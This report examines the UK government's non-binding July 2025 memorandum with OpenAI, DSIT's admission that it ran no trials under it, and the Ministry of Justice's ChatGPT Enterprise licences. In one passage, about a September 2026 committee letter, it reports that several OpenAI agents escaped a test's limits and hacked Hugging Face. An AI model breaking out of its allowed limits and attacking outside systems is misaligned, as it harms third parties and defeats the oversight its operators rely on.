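# The UK government's agreement with OpenAI and the absence of pilots under it

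## What the UK and OpenAI agreed in July 2025

On 21 July 2025 the UK government and OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, signed a memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence (AI). Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, signed for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed for the company. The memorandum covers using AI in government and business, building AI infrastructure, and exchanging technical information about AI models. It is about 600 words long, and neither side can enforce it in court.

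By March 2026, DSIT had run no trials under the government's agreement with OpenAI. In January 2026, ministers had reported in DSIT's progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), that 38 of the 50 actions in the national AI plan were met. The government broke up DSIT in July 2026. Whether the lack of trials amounts to a broken promise depends on what the two sides promised, and that depends on a few verbs in the agreement.

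### The Action Plan, pilots and procurement

Parts of the memorandum refer to 50 recommendations that Kyle had commissioned from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur. DSIT published them in January 2025 as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) (the Action Plan). Clifford grouped them under three aims: laying the foundations (computing power, data, skills and regulation), getting the public and private sectors to use AI, and building up home-grown AI companies. The government accepted nearly all the recommendations the same month.

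Clifford recommended an approach called "Scan > Pilot > Scale" for public services. Scanning means keeping up with what AI can do and matching it to the government's problems. Piloting means building a prototype, or buying one quickly on a small budget, then evaluating it and publishing the results. Scaling means spreading the pilots that worked across organisations.

A pilot, or trial, is a limited use of a tool, for a set time, to learn whether it works. Deployment means making a tool available for ordinary work or public use, and it can happen without a pilot first. In *The Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2025), the Government Digital Service (GDS), the unit that runs GOV.UK and builds shared digital services, said it wanted pilots to test promising tools, stop weak ones quickly, and record lessons from failures as well as successes. Ten months later, GDS reported in *What we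 learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) that departments could pilot AI well enough but were slow to get beyond the pilot because of procurement rules, unready data and the difficulty of showing value early.

Under section 1 of the *Procurement Act 2023*, in force since February 2025, procurement means awarding, entering into and managing a contract, along with any step towards doing so. Before a public body signs a contract worth more than £5 million, section 52 of the Act requires it to set and publish at least three key performance indicators, unless it considers that they would not suit the contract.

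Clifford placed partnerships with AI companies in the scanning stage. Under his action 33, officials would meet companies' product teams, hear about upcoming releases and describe the problems they want solved. In its *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), DSIT agreed to "explore" such partnerships and scheduled an update for summer 2025, when the OpenAI memorandum appeared. The memorandum does not cite action 33, so the connection is an inference. If the inference is correct, an agreement of this kind comes one stage before any pilot in the government's own scheme.

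### Legal status

According to its closing lines, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is voluntary and not legally binding, and it does not affect any binding agreements between the parties.

The term "memorandum of understanding" has no specific meaning in English law, according to the University of Cambridge's staff guide, *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)*. A document with any title becomes a contract if it has the basic elements of one: an offer, an acceptance and an intention to create legal relations. DSIT and OpenAI explicitly disclaimed that intention, so neither can sue the other if OpenAI never builds anything in Britain or DSIT never introduces the company to any department.

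The closing lines also include the awkwardly worded statement that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". This probably means that OpenAI gained neither an advantage nor a disadvantage in later competitions for government contracts. A department would still have to buy any OpenAI product through the ordinary procurement process.

A memorandum of understanding can be specific without being legally binding. The Department for Education's *Guide to writing a memorandum of understanding (MOU)*, last updated in 2019 and meant for schools entering partnerships, describes such a document as having "moral force" without legal obligations. It still advises schools to include measurable objectives, a time frame (with dates for any pilot phase), review points, a method of evaluation, the names of the people in charge and any money that each partner will contribute.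 DSIT had no duty to follow the guide, but the guide shows that voluntary status does not explain the lack of metrics in the OpenAI memorandum, contrary to the trade publication Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*. Schools that followed the guide would have better means of checking on each other than the UK and OpenAI gave themselves.

### What the parties undertook to do

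The memorandum opens with a shared vision, in which DSIT and OpenAI say that they want the UK to remain a leader in AI and that they support its goal of building "sovereign AI". Here the term means that the country keeps driving research and takes an active part in developing the technology. This is looser than the usual meaning, AI capability that a country controls for itself, which would not fit an agreement with a company from San Francisco.

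Three operative parts follow. Each has one sentence with "will" that states what the parties undertake, and one or more sentences with "may" that list what the work could involve.

On adoption, OpenAI and DSIT "will collaborate to identify opportunities" for deploying advanced AI models in government and the private sector. The aim is to help civil servants work more efficiently and to help small businesses and citizens navigate public services. The only firm commitment here is to identify opportunities, which a few meetings and a written list would satisfy.

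The more concrete items in this part are all introduced with "may". The work may include initiatives across several departments, in areas such as justice, defence and security, and education technology. It may also include exploring how to deploy AI in the public sector in line with UK safety standards, workshops on AI skills, and ways of gathering the public's views. The closest this part comes to mentioning a trial is the phrase "demonstrating best use of cutting-edge technology in the UK", which describes what the cross-departmental initiatives would mean if they went ahead.

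The infrastructure part is weaker still. OpenAI "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" to the infrastructure priorities in the Action Plan. This may include "exploring" the company's participation in AI Growth Zones, the areas where the government eases planning and power supply for AI data centres. OpenAI could do everything the sentence on Growth Zones describes by looking at one site and turning it down. The parties may also explore building research facilities that use AI. They gave no location, sum of money, number of chips or amount of electrical power.

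On technical information, the agreement uses "will" for a broader commitment, which is to work towards a result. OpenAI and "the UK government" will collaborate to improve understanding of what AI models can do and of their security risks, and to mitigate those risks. The other parts of the agreement name only DSIT, not the whole government. The collaboration could build on OpenAI's existing work with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The specific forms it might take are again optional: a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research, efforts to spread knowledge of AI risks across government, and safeguards to protect the public. The text gives no measure for judging whether the two sides have improved their understanding enough.

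The memorandum has no budget, timetable, named project or measure of success. It also has no end date, no named official responsible for it and no arrangement for reporting on progress. A pilot would have been an obvious way to carry out the adoption part, and the parties left room for one but did not promise it.

### What ministers and OpenAI said at the launch

The UK government's press release, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, is less cautious in places than the memorandum. Much of it is conditional, saying that OpenAI "could look to invest in" AI Growth Zones and "could also work with government" on improving public services. But the summary at the top says the initiative will lead OpenAI to share more technical information with the AI Security Institute, while the memorandum lists the new sharing programme among the things that the work may include.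 The release similarly presents it as definite that the partnership will explore uses of AI in justice, defence and education.

Altman spoke of "turning ambition to action". Kyle made the strongest claims for the partnership, saying it "will see more of their work taking place in the UK" and would bring well-paid technology jobs and investment in infrastructure. The memorandum contains no commitments on jobs or investment. OpenAI announced alongside the agreement that it intended to expand its London office, but this was not a term of the agreement. The office had opened in 2023 and had just over 100 staff at the time.

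OpenAI's written statement was more accurate, describing the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore" (OpenAI, 2025). Some press coverage made the deal sound firmer than it was. The BBC's *OpenAI and UK sign deal to use AI in public services* correctly called it a statement of intent, but also said the parties "will" develop safeguards to protect the public, which is another thing the agreement says they "may" do.

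The government was already using OpenAI's models before it signed the agreement, according to the launch material. The models ran several tools in Humphrey, a set of AI assistants for civil servants. One of these, Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the public's responses to government consultations. The UK government said the software did this in minutes, while officials took weeks. The government had also built a chatbot on OpenAI's technology to help small businesses find advice on GOV.UK. ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* noted that another Humphrey tool, Redbox, let civil servants choose between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

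Departments had already used OpenAI's products without the memorandum, so if a department uses one after July 2025, that alone is not evidence that the memorandum achieved anything. Such evidence would have to indicate that the work began because of the memorandum, which is hard to establish because the text names no projects.

### The first objections

The agreement drew criticism within a day. In The Guardian's *UK government urged to offer more transparency over OpenAI deal* (2025), Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the memorandum "very thin on detail". She wanted to know which public data OpenAI could use to train its models, and wanted a guarantee that the data would stay in the UK and under UK law. She also cited past failures in public sector technology, including Horizon, the Post Office accounting system whose faults led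 to the wrongful conviction of sub-postmasters. Martha Dark of Foxglove, which campaigns for fairer technology, called the agreement "hopelessly vague".

The critics were right that the memorandum lacked detail, as its text shows. Other complaints had less to do with its terms. Computing reported that Wayne Holmes, who studies AI and education at University College London, thought it "just crazy" to sign a memorandum with an AI company at all, but his target was enthusiasm for AI in general. Megan Kirkwood, a fellow at the policy outlet Tech Policy Press, wrote in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* (2025) that the deal was one more step in embedding dominant American firms in public institutions. The government had also struck deals with Anthropic and Google earlier that year. Kyle had dined with Altman in March and April, according to the BBC. At a Google event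 in July, ITPro reported, he said he had met the technology sector 28 times in six months and would not apologise for it.

Sameer Vuyyuru, the chief AI and product officer at Capita, a company that sells AI services to public bodies, raised a more practical doubt. He told The Guardian that the public sector wanted the savings from AI but had yet to work out how best to buy it. Vuyyuru had a commercial interest in the subject, but the procurement difficulties that GDS reported a year later suggest he had a point.

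The sharpest exchange was over data. The BBC reported that the agreement "could give OpenAI access to government data", and Dark argued that the state's "treasure trove of public data" would be worth a great deal to OpenAI in training the next version of ChatGPT. The memorandum has no clause on public data, so it neither grants access nor rules it out. But it was reasonable to ask whether data was part of the agreement. In January DSIT had said that a new unit, set up to secure the UK a stake in advanced AI, would explore making "high-potential data sets" available to the companies it partnered with. The July press release then named OpenAI as an example of the companies that the government's sovereign AI money would help it to partner with.

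DSIT denied it the same day, in a statement that The Guardian added to its article about an hour after publication. A spokesperson said the partnership "does not give OpenAI access to government datasets" and that any future decisions, including on procurement, would go through the usual processes. The statement correctly described what the parties had signed, but left open what they might agree later.

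An MP pressed the point in a written question on 29 August, asking what steps the department was taking to protect public data when working alongside a commercial company. The answer came on 17 September from a junior minister at DSIT. Kanishka Narayan (2025), in *OpenAI*, named no new steps. He relied on existing data protection law, the enforcement powers of the Information Commissioner's Office (the UK's data protection regulator) and the right of individuals to go to law if someone misuses their data. (A year later Narayan was Minister for AI, the title under which Onwurah wrote to him in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).)

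Narayan did, however, state on the parliamentary record that the memorandum gave OpenAI no access to public data and committed the government to no spending. Any pilot that cost money would therefore have needed a separate budget and a decision to spend it.

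## The March 2026 answer that no trials had taken place

Valliance, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, asked DSIT under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 what the agreement with OpenAI had produced. The Act requires a public body to say whether it holds the recorded information requested and, unless an exemption applies, to release it. *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Valliance asked when the partnership would start to benefit the public, what problems the government wanted to tackle first, and how many projects had got past the experimental stage.

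DSIT replied that it held no such information. It added that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI", as quoted in UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU*. The question about projects moving beyond experimentation had wrongly assumed that DSIT had run experiments.

The Guardian reported the reply on 21 March 2026, exactly eight months after the signing, and the trade press followed on 23 and 24 March. UKTN and Lagonsin both said seven months had passed without a trial. If they were counting to the date of the reply, DSIT sent it in late February or the first three weeks of March.

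Valliance sells AI consulting, so it stands to gain when organisations conclude that they are adopting AI too slowly. According to IT Brief UK, it launched with $15 million of private equity funding and an offer to charge fees only when a project achieves specified business results. That sales pitch gives it an obvious reason to argue that Britain's problem with AI is delivery. This is a reason to be cautious about Valliance's interpretation of the reply, but not to doubt the reply itself, which came from DSIT and was embarrassing to the department.

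### How far the reply goes

The reply is strong evidence on the narrow point it covers. DSIT had no motive to understate its own activity, and officials stated what the department had not done, although a freedom of information request only required them to deal with its records.

Some of the coverage overstated DSIT's answer. UKTN's headline was that no OpenAI trials had taken place since the signing, which omits both the department and the words "under the memorandum". Lagonsin wrote that "the UK government" had run no trials under the agreement, but DSIT was answering only for itself. The memorandum lists justice, defence and education technology as areas for possible work. These belong to other departments, which answer such requests separately. Any of them could have tried an OpenAI product without DSIT holding a record of it.

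Still, a pilot was most likely to start in DSIT, which had signed the agreement and at the time contained GDS. Its reply therefore rules out more than the same reply from, say, the Department for Transport would.

The word "trials" also excludes many activities. A department that gave its staff a chatbot without testing it first would have deployed it without running a trial. A skills workshop or a list of promising uses would not count either, though both fall within the memorandum. The AI Security Institute, which was also part of DSIT, tests OpenAI's models for security risks, but that is different from trying out a tool in a public service.

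"Under the memorandum" is harder to define, because the parties named no projects. The OpenAI models in Humphrey were in use before the signing and clearly fall outside it. Somebody has to decide whether later work belongs to the agreement, and the text gives no test for deciding. A department could leave a project out when answering a request about the memorandum, include it when listing the partnership's achievements, and defend both statements.

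The reply also has a date. A pilot that began in April 2026 would not contradict it.

### The work that DSIT and OpenAI pointed to

DSIT and OpenAI responded to the disclosure by pointing to work under way that the request had not covered. A junior DSIT minister had already given Parliament some examples on 18 March, three days before The Guardian's report. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) answered a question about the government's memoranda with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He wrote that the government was "already working with these firms to deliver on UK objectives". He said OpenAI was collaborating with the Ministry of Justice "to support businesses with AI innovation". He also cited research with the AI Security Institute, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed dozens of vulnerabilities in their models before releasing them.

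These examples show some activity between the government and OpenAI since July 2025, but not that DSIT had run a trial, and Narayan did not claim that it had.

The Ministry of Justice's work with OpenAI, which includes the use of ChatGPT, also raises a problem for DSIT, whether or not it came under the memorandum. If it did, DSIT's reply to Valliance was accurate but omitted the agreement's best result, either because another department was doing the work or because DSIT did not regard it as a trial. If it did not, the work was irrelevant in an answer about what the memorandum had committed OpenAI to deliver. Narayan wrote only that the government was working with the company, which is compatible with both possibilities.

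The AI Security Institute's work is weaker evidence that the memorandum achieved anything, because DSIT and OpenAI described that work in the memorandum as an existing partnership that they might expand. Narayan did not tell Parliament whether the partnership had expanded since July 2025, or how many of the dozens of fixes were OpenAI's.

### Execution or intent

Tarek Nseir, a co-founder of Valliance, saw the lack of trials as a failure of execution or of intent. He told the trade press that Britain had plenty of ambition and spending, but "in truth the issue is in delivery". He argued that business leaders look to public services when they decide how fast to adopt AI. If the government's flagship partnerships made no visible progress, he said, public trust would erode and businesses would hesitate.

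Lagonsin's comment about spending does not fit this agreement. The £4 billion Lagonsin mentioned was for AI contracts across government, but the memorandum did not commit the government to spend anything, as Narayan had told Parliament in September 2025.

It is also doubtful that poor execution explains the lack of trials, since neither DSIT nor OpenAI has pointed to a planned pilot that fell through. A general inability to run pilots doesn't explain it either, because according to GDS, departments could run AI pilots well enough and their difficulties began afterwards.

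It seems more likely that nobody set out to run a pilot under the memorandum, possibly for mundane reasons. Officials could already try OpenAI's models through Humphrey without it. The agreement came with no money, and nobody in particular was responsible for it. Peter Kyle, who had signed it and been its loudest advocate, had also left the job, and Liz Kendall was Technology Secretary by early December 2025. All of this is circumstantial. Minutes of meetings between DSIT and OpenAI would be much better evidence, since they would show whether the two sides ever discussed a pilot.

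Nseir offered no evidence for his claim about the effect on businesses. Lagonsin noted that official figures show only a minority of companies use AI, and that executives are still working out where it produces reliable returns. That uncertainty is enough to explain their hesitation without the OpenAI agreement, which most of them have probably never thought about. A better version of Nseir's argument is that those executives could have learned something about returns from a government pilot with published results, and the memorandum produced no such results.

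Some critics might have preferred no trials to a successful trial of OpenAI's products. UKTN pointed out that many supporters of "sovereign" AI, meaning AI from British companies, were already unhappy with the government's apparent preference for American companies. OpenAI had also recently faced a backlash over its partnership with the US Department of War.

### No agreed measure of progress

Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that researches the effects of data and AI on society, made a different objection, that there was no way to measure the agreement's progress. The text supports his objection, since it contains no targets, dates or reporting requirements.

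The institute's polling also came into the argument, through its finding that 84% of people worry about the government favouring the technology sector. But the poll dealt only with the regulation of AI. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes it as a nationally representative survey of 1,928 adults living in the UK, conducted in late 2025. The 84% were worried that ministers, "when regulating AI", would put the technology sector's needs before the public's.

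The margin of error from chance alone is about two percentage points for a sample of that size, so a large majority certainly expressed this concern. But the question was about regulation, and the OpenAI memorandum does not regulate anything. The institute also ran the poll months before the disclosure, so its results don't measure reactions to the news about trials. Parker, who works at the institute and was arguing for stricter rules, treated the answers as showing a perception that the government already puts companies first. That goes a little beyond the wording, because people can be concerned that the government might favour companies without believing that it does.

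Parker reported that 51% of people in the same poll do not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. This majority is much smaller, but the result is closer to the subject of the memorandum because it concerns the companies themselves. It is a reason to publish clear terms when the government works with one of them. In *Troubling or trusted*, an article on big technology companies' role in public sector AI, Parker called greater transparency "a key first step" towards public trust.

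Nseir argues that slow progress erodes trust, but 89% of the poll's respondents agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". This suggests that much of the public would be more patient with a slow start than Nseir expects. It is not an argument against trials, which are one way to find out whether a product is safe.

Davies's objection does not depend on the poll, and the government had a chance to answer it in Parliament. On 9 March 2026 DSIT received a written question asking whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under their memoranda. Narayan named none in his answer of 18 March, the one that mentioned the Ministry of Justice. He wrote that the government had signed the memoranda "to support industry cooperation" and referred the questioner to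 the full texts on GOV.UK. The OpenAI memorandum contains no measurable deliverables.

Narayan did not write that there were no deliverables, and the parties may have agreed some in private. This seems unlikely, because a minister who had a list of deliverables would have had good reason to mention it when asked directly, even if he could not publish the details. He instead gave examples of activities, with no targets to judge them by.

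He also did not mention that DSIT had run no trials under the OpenAI agreement. The question was not about trials, so he was not obliged to. But if the press counted the seven months up to the date of DSIT's reply, the department may already have told Valliance about the lack of trials by the time he answered.

The parties could have measured progress without difficulty, even under an agreement this loose. They had undertaken to identify opportunities for using AI, and they could have published a list of those they identified.

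### Whether anyone broke a promise

The absence of trials does not breach the wording of the memorandum, in which DSIT and OpenAI agreed only to identify opportunities. It is also consistent with the Action Plan, which put such partnerships in the scanning stage.

Narayan described the agreements in similar terms on 24 March, when he answered another written question. It asked what assessment the department had made of how concentrating AI partnerships on a few large American companies might affect competition and innovation in Britain's AI market. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) called the memoranda "a framework for voluntary collaboration" that allowed the government and its partners to "explore areas of mutual interest". This is a fair summary of the OpenAI text, and far more modest than Kyle's claims at the launch about jobs and investment.

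This defence would excuse almost anything, because a few meetings would have been enough to comply with the agreement's text.

It is unclear how far they met even this low standard. Valliance had asked which problems the government had prioritised, and a department that had spent seven months identifying opportunities with OpenAI would normally have a record of them. If DSIT's statement that it held no such information covered this question as well as the one about projects, nobody there had written down a set of priorities. Officials may still have discussed opportunities with the company without listing them, and the work at the Ministry of Justice is the best evidence that somebody in government identified at least one.

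Critics have a stronger case against the way ministers presented the agreement. The UK government's press release said the partnership would explore where to deploy AI in justice, defence and education, in order to "demonstrate the opportunity" to make public services more efficient. Somebody who read this in July 2025 could reasonably have expected some kind of demonstration by the following spring, although the memorandum itself promised none.

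### The agreement after DSIT

The partnership suffered another setback after the disclosure. By mid-April OpenAI had paused Stargate UK, its planned data centre project. Narayan (2026) responded in *AI Growth Zones* that investment decisions "are a matter for private companies".

On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it was breaking up DSIT, the department that had signed the memorandum, and sharing out its work. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. A new AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser on AI, would drive the overall strategy. GDS went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The business department took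 on science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

This leaves the memorandum without an obvious owner. The Cabinet Office is now responsible for two of the memorandum's three areas, adoption and the exchange of technical information. Responsibility for the third, infrastructure, is less clear because the Cabinet Office did not state in its fact sheet which department would take over AI data centres or the AI Growth Zones. GDS, the team best placed to build a pilot, is now in a different department from the officials who lead on AI adoption.

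The Cabinet Office did not mention the memorandum in the fact sheet, which is unsurprising in a short document about the whole of government. The break-up of DSIT did not automatically end the agreement, because the text has no end date and no clause about what happens if one party ceases to exist. A contract would have required the government to decide who took over DSIT's obligations, but the memorandum is a voluntary statement of intent that imposes none. It therefore continues in practice only if a successor department chooses to act on it.

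The change also makes Valliance's exercise harder to repeat. A single request to DSIT covered the signatory, GDS and the AI Security Institute. The same coverage would now require requests to at least the Cabinet Office and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and either could accurately reply that it had run no trials even if the other had.

Narayan, who had answered Parliament's questions about the memorandum in 2025 and 2026, was still in charge of AI after DSIT had gone. He became Minister for AI, attending Cabinet, with a post split between the Cabinet Office and the new business department. He could therefore have explained what had become of the agreement.

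On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about a safety incident involving OpenAI. In July, several of the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments from the leading AI companies were sufficient, or was considering new legal requirements. She did not raise the OpenAI memorandum, which she had criticised early on, although the memorandum is itself a voluntary agreement and one of its stated purposes is to reduce security risks.

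Between the written answers of March 2026 and early December, the government appears to have published nothing on whether the memorandum still stands or whether any department has started a pilot under it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to Sam Altman on 7 December. According to the Prime Minister's Office's short account, *PM call with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026), they discussed an international agreement on limits for AI and agreed on the importance of "close alignment" in managing AI's risks while using it to drive growth and improve public services. The account does not mention the memorandum or any pilot.

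## ChatGPT at the Ministry of Justice

In March 2026 Narayan named only one department as working with OpenAI, the Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for courts, prisons and probation in England and Wales. The ministry had started paying for 2,500 licences for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations, in October 2025. Its earlier pilot of the product had begun before DSIT signed the memorandum.

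### The contract

OpenAI announced the agreement on 22 October 2025. The company's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) said that 2,500 ministry employees would get ChatGPT Enterprise after a "successful pilot". David Lammy, the Deputy Prime Minister and Justice Secretary, promoted the deal at an OpenAI event in London.

The ministry bought the licences from CDW, a software reseller. According to the award notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of contracts, the ministry used an existing framework agreement, a list of suppliers approved in advance. Bidding closed on 8 September and CDW won on 25 September. The notice describes the purchase as "MoJ Foundational AI Tool Licence procurement" and does not mention OpenAI or ChatGPT. The redacted contract, the Ministry of Justice's *Order Form for Competed Goods and Services*, links the purchase to OpenAI. It covers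 2,500 licences and includes data protection terms signed with OpenAI.

The first year, from 1 October 2025, cost £844,175, or about £338 per licence (£28 a month). The notice's value of £6,753,400 is a ceiling, exactly eight times the cost of the first year. It assumes that the ministry expands to 10,000 licences and keeps them all for two years at the same price.

Some coverage misdescribed the ministry's agreement. Computer Weekly called the deal itself a memorandum of understanding, although it is a binding purchase. The title of Kirkwood's *Despite Risks, the UK’s Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT* (2025) exaggerates the deal's scale, since the licences cover less than 3% of the ministry's roughly 95,000 staff. Judges have access to a different product, Microsoft's Copilot.

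### The justice plan and the memorandum

Ten days after the memorandum, the Ministry of Justice published its *AI action plan for justice* (2025), a three-year plan, subject to funding, with three priorities: improving leadership, data and procurement; introducing AI tools across the justice system; and investing in staff and outside partners. It follows the "Scan, Pilot, Scale" method of the national Action Plan. The ministry promised every employee a secure AI assistant by December 2025. It gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise and tools built by the government as examples, and said in a footnote that it treated all suppliers equally.

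The plan also said that the ministry was the first department to pilot ChatGPT Enterprise, so the pilot was already running by the end of July. It had probably been running for some time. In *What I learned from co-authoring the AI Action Plan for Justice*, Hasford (2025), a fellow in the ministry's Justice AI Unit, described using ChatGPT Enterprise to draft and criticise the plan's many versions, and said that the work had involved months of consultation. The pilot was under way before anyone signed the memorandum, so the memorandum can hardly have prompted it.

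The memorandum could still have prompted the purchase in October, but most of the evidence points to the justice plan, which OpenAI said the agreement "supports". OpenAI began its announcement by recalling the memorandum and described the new agreement as building on its momentum. But at the end it listed "new public sector partnerships" separately from "our ongoing work through the MOU". The Ministry of Justice's press release, *OpenAI to expand into UK Data hosting after major growth deal*, does not mention the memorandum and credits OpenAI's "ongoing partnership with the Ministry of Justice".

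The ministry would probably have bought the licences without the memorandum, because it had its own pilot, plan and purchasing process. The memorandum does name justice as an area for possible work, though, and good relations between OpenAI and ministers may have helped.

The ministry kept its promise to staff mainly through a different assistant, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, rather than ChatGPT. On 20 October, two days before OpenAI's announcement, Jake Richards told Parliament on the ministry's behalf that all staff already had a secure AI assistant (Parallel Parliament, *Administration of Justice*, 2025). He added that the ministry was working to deploy more advanced tools for research and data analysis, which is roughly the role it later gave ChatGPT.

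### Storing data in the UK

OpenAI's October announcement also introduced UK data residency. From 24 October 2025, business customers could choose to have OpenAI store their data in the UK, and the ministry was to be the first to do so. The option was also open to universities and to developers who build OpenAI's models into their own software.

The option covers data "at rest", such as saved conversations, uploaded files and their backups. It does not cover inference, the step in which a model produces an answer. According to OpenAI's help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, customers could keep inference within the United States, Europe or the United Arab Emirates as of late October 2026, but not the UK. An official's question may therefore be processed abroad, even though OpenAI stores the conversation in Britain. Login details, billing information and anything sent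 to an outside service, such as a web search, may also leave the country.

The press release said that businesses could now use "secure, sovereign servers". "Sovereign" here means only that the servers are in Britain, since an American company still provides the service. The option partly addresses Chi Onwurah's early concerns about where public data is kept and whether it is used in training. The ministry can now keep its saved conversations in the country. OpenAI does not train its models on business customers' data unless they opt in, according to its *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (2025).

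The ministry's claim in the press release that the new option was "secured through" its partnership with OpenAI is hard to believe in full. OpenAI had offered storage in Europe since February 2025, and by 27 October an update to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) listed the UK alongside eight other countries, including Japan, Canada and India. A large British customer may have led OpenAI to offer UK storage sooner, but the company was extending the same feature to much of the world.

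UK storage is also the most likely explanation for Narayan's statement, in his answer of March 2026, that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice "to support businesses with AI innovation". A justice ministry would not normally run a business support scheme, and neither side appears to have announced one. The October press release began by saying that British businesses would benefit from the deal, and it called UK storage "a major boost to business". Narayan seems to have shortened this. If so, he told Parliament about the agreement's least direct benefit and left out the 2,500 licences.

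### What the ministry measured

OpenAI said that the Ministry of Justice's pilot had shown time savings in writing, legal and compliance work, research and document analysis, but gave no figures. *AI Assistants*, a page on the ministry's AI website, reported that users saved an average of about 30 minutes a day in pilots with more than 2,000 users across human resources, policy, probation and the courts service.

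That figure combines ChatGPT Enterprise with Microsoft 365 Copilot, so it does not show the effect of ChatGPT alone. The ministry did not say how many people used each product, how long the pilots lasted or how it chose the participants. It also did not say whether it timed people at work or asked them to estimate how much time they had saved, which matters because enthusiastic users may overestimate. It described no comparison group. It published four comments from staff, all favourable, and nothing on errors or the time spent correcting them.

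The low price may explain why the ministry went ahead on such thin evidence. If ChatGPT saved only three minutes a day, a tenth of the reported time, it would save 11 hours over a year of 220 working days. A £338 licence would then cost about £31 per hour saved, which is probably close to the cost of an hour of an official's time. On this rough calculation, even that small saving would make ChatGPT worth buying, provided that staff used the time well and did not lose it checking the output.

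But the calculation compares ChatGPT with having no assistant, and everyone at the ministry already had Copilot Chat. The ministry needed to know how much ChatGPT added to that, which the combined figure doesn't show. A useful evaluation would have given similar groups of staff one tool or the other for a few months and compared the time they took and the quality of their work. The government has published measured results for Microsoft 365 Copilot elsewhere, so evaluating an office assistant is feasible.

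Under a headline about OpenAI, the press release also said that thousands of staff would use AI to cut 240,000 days of administrative work. This much bigger number has little to do with ChatGPT. Further down, the release explains that it is a forecast of the most that AI across the whole ministry might save in a year, and gives the example of Justice Transcribe, a tool the ministry built itself to record and summarise probation officers' meetings.

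The ministry fell short of its own plan. In it, the ministry said that every AI project would have clear, quantifiable measures, chosen at the start, including accuracy, user satisfaction, time saved and value for money. It also promised short pilots with measured results, and said it would extend contracts only when a product had shown "tangible value". In the ChatGPT contract, the section for key performance indicators reads "Not used".

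That entry is weaker evidence than it looks. Such indicators usually measure whether a supplier is doing its job, and CDW's job was to deliver licence keys electronically. The legal duty to set indicators for contracts above £5 million probably did not apply, because the framework agreement dates from January 2024, before the Procurement Act came into force. The ministry may have evaluated ChatGPT privately without putting any measures in the contract, but it has published no results.

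The Ministry of Justice has been more open about Justice Transcribe than about ChatGPT. Its *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) reports that staff used the tool to summarise more than 1.2 million meetings between October 2025 and late July 2026. This figure doesn't show whether their work improved, but no similar count is available for ChatGPT. The lack of evidence extends beyond OpenAI's product. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (July 2026) concluded that the use of AI in the justice system was "materially outpacing" independent evidence about its effects on the people that the system serves.

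### A deployment but not a trial

Tarek Nseir of Valliance argues that giving staff a chatbot is an ordinary software purchase. The government counts it as progress under the agreement with OpenAI.

The contract supports Nseir's description. The ministry bought standard licences from a reseller, and according to the implementation plan, no additional work was needed because a pilot was already in place. The purchase did not require redesigning a court process or building a new public service.

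The government can fairly defend the purchase by saying that useful software reaches people through ordinary buying. It can also argue that the memorandum was meant to identify opportunities to deploy AI, and that thousands of officials using a product in their daily work is a more substantial result than another small experiment. This is a much weaker defence of the memorandum, because the pilot came before it and the ministry had its own reasons to buy.

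None of this contradicts DSIT's reply to Valliance, because the work was in another department. The ministry also distinguishes pilots from scaling, as the Justice AI Unit's *Our Work* explains, and puts ChatGPT in the scaling stage. The October licences were therefore a deployment, and the earlier trial was the pilot.

The ministry bought a limited number of ChatGPT licences for one year, with options to extend the contract and to buy up to four times as many. It could have used that year as a trial by deciding in advance what to measure and what result would justify buying more. That would have given it evidence from a larger group using the tool for longer and in ordinary conditions.

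Measuring after a pilot matters because results can get worse. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, says the Home Office uses two AI tools in every asylum decision. One of them summarises asylum cases. The group found that this tool's error rate was higher in later spot checks than in the pilot, and that Home Office specialists had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. A wrong summary in an asylum case can do far more harm than a clumsy email, so the Ministry of Justice's office use of ChatGPT may not need the same scrutiny. But good pilot results would not show that ChatGPT still works well there a year later.

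### The position in late 2026

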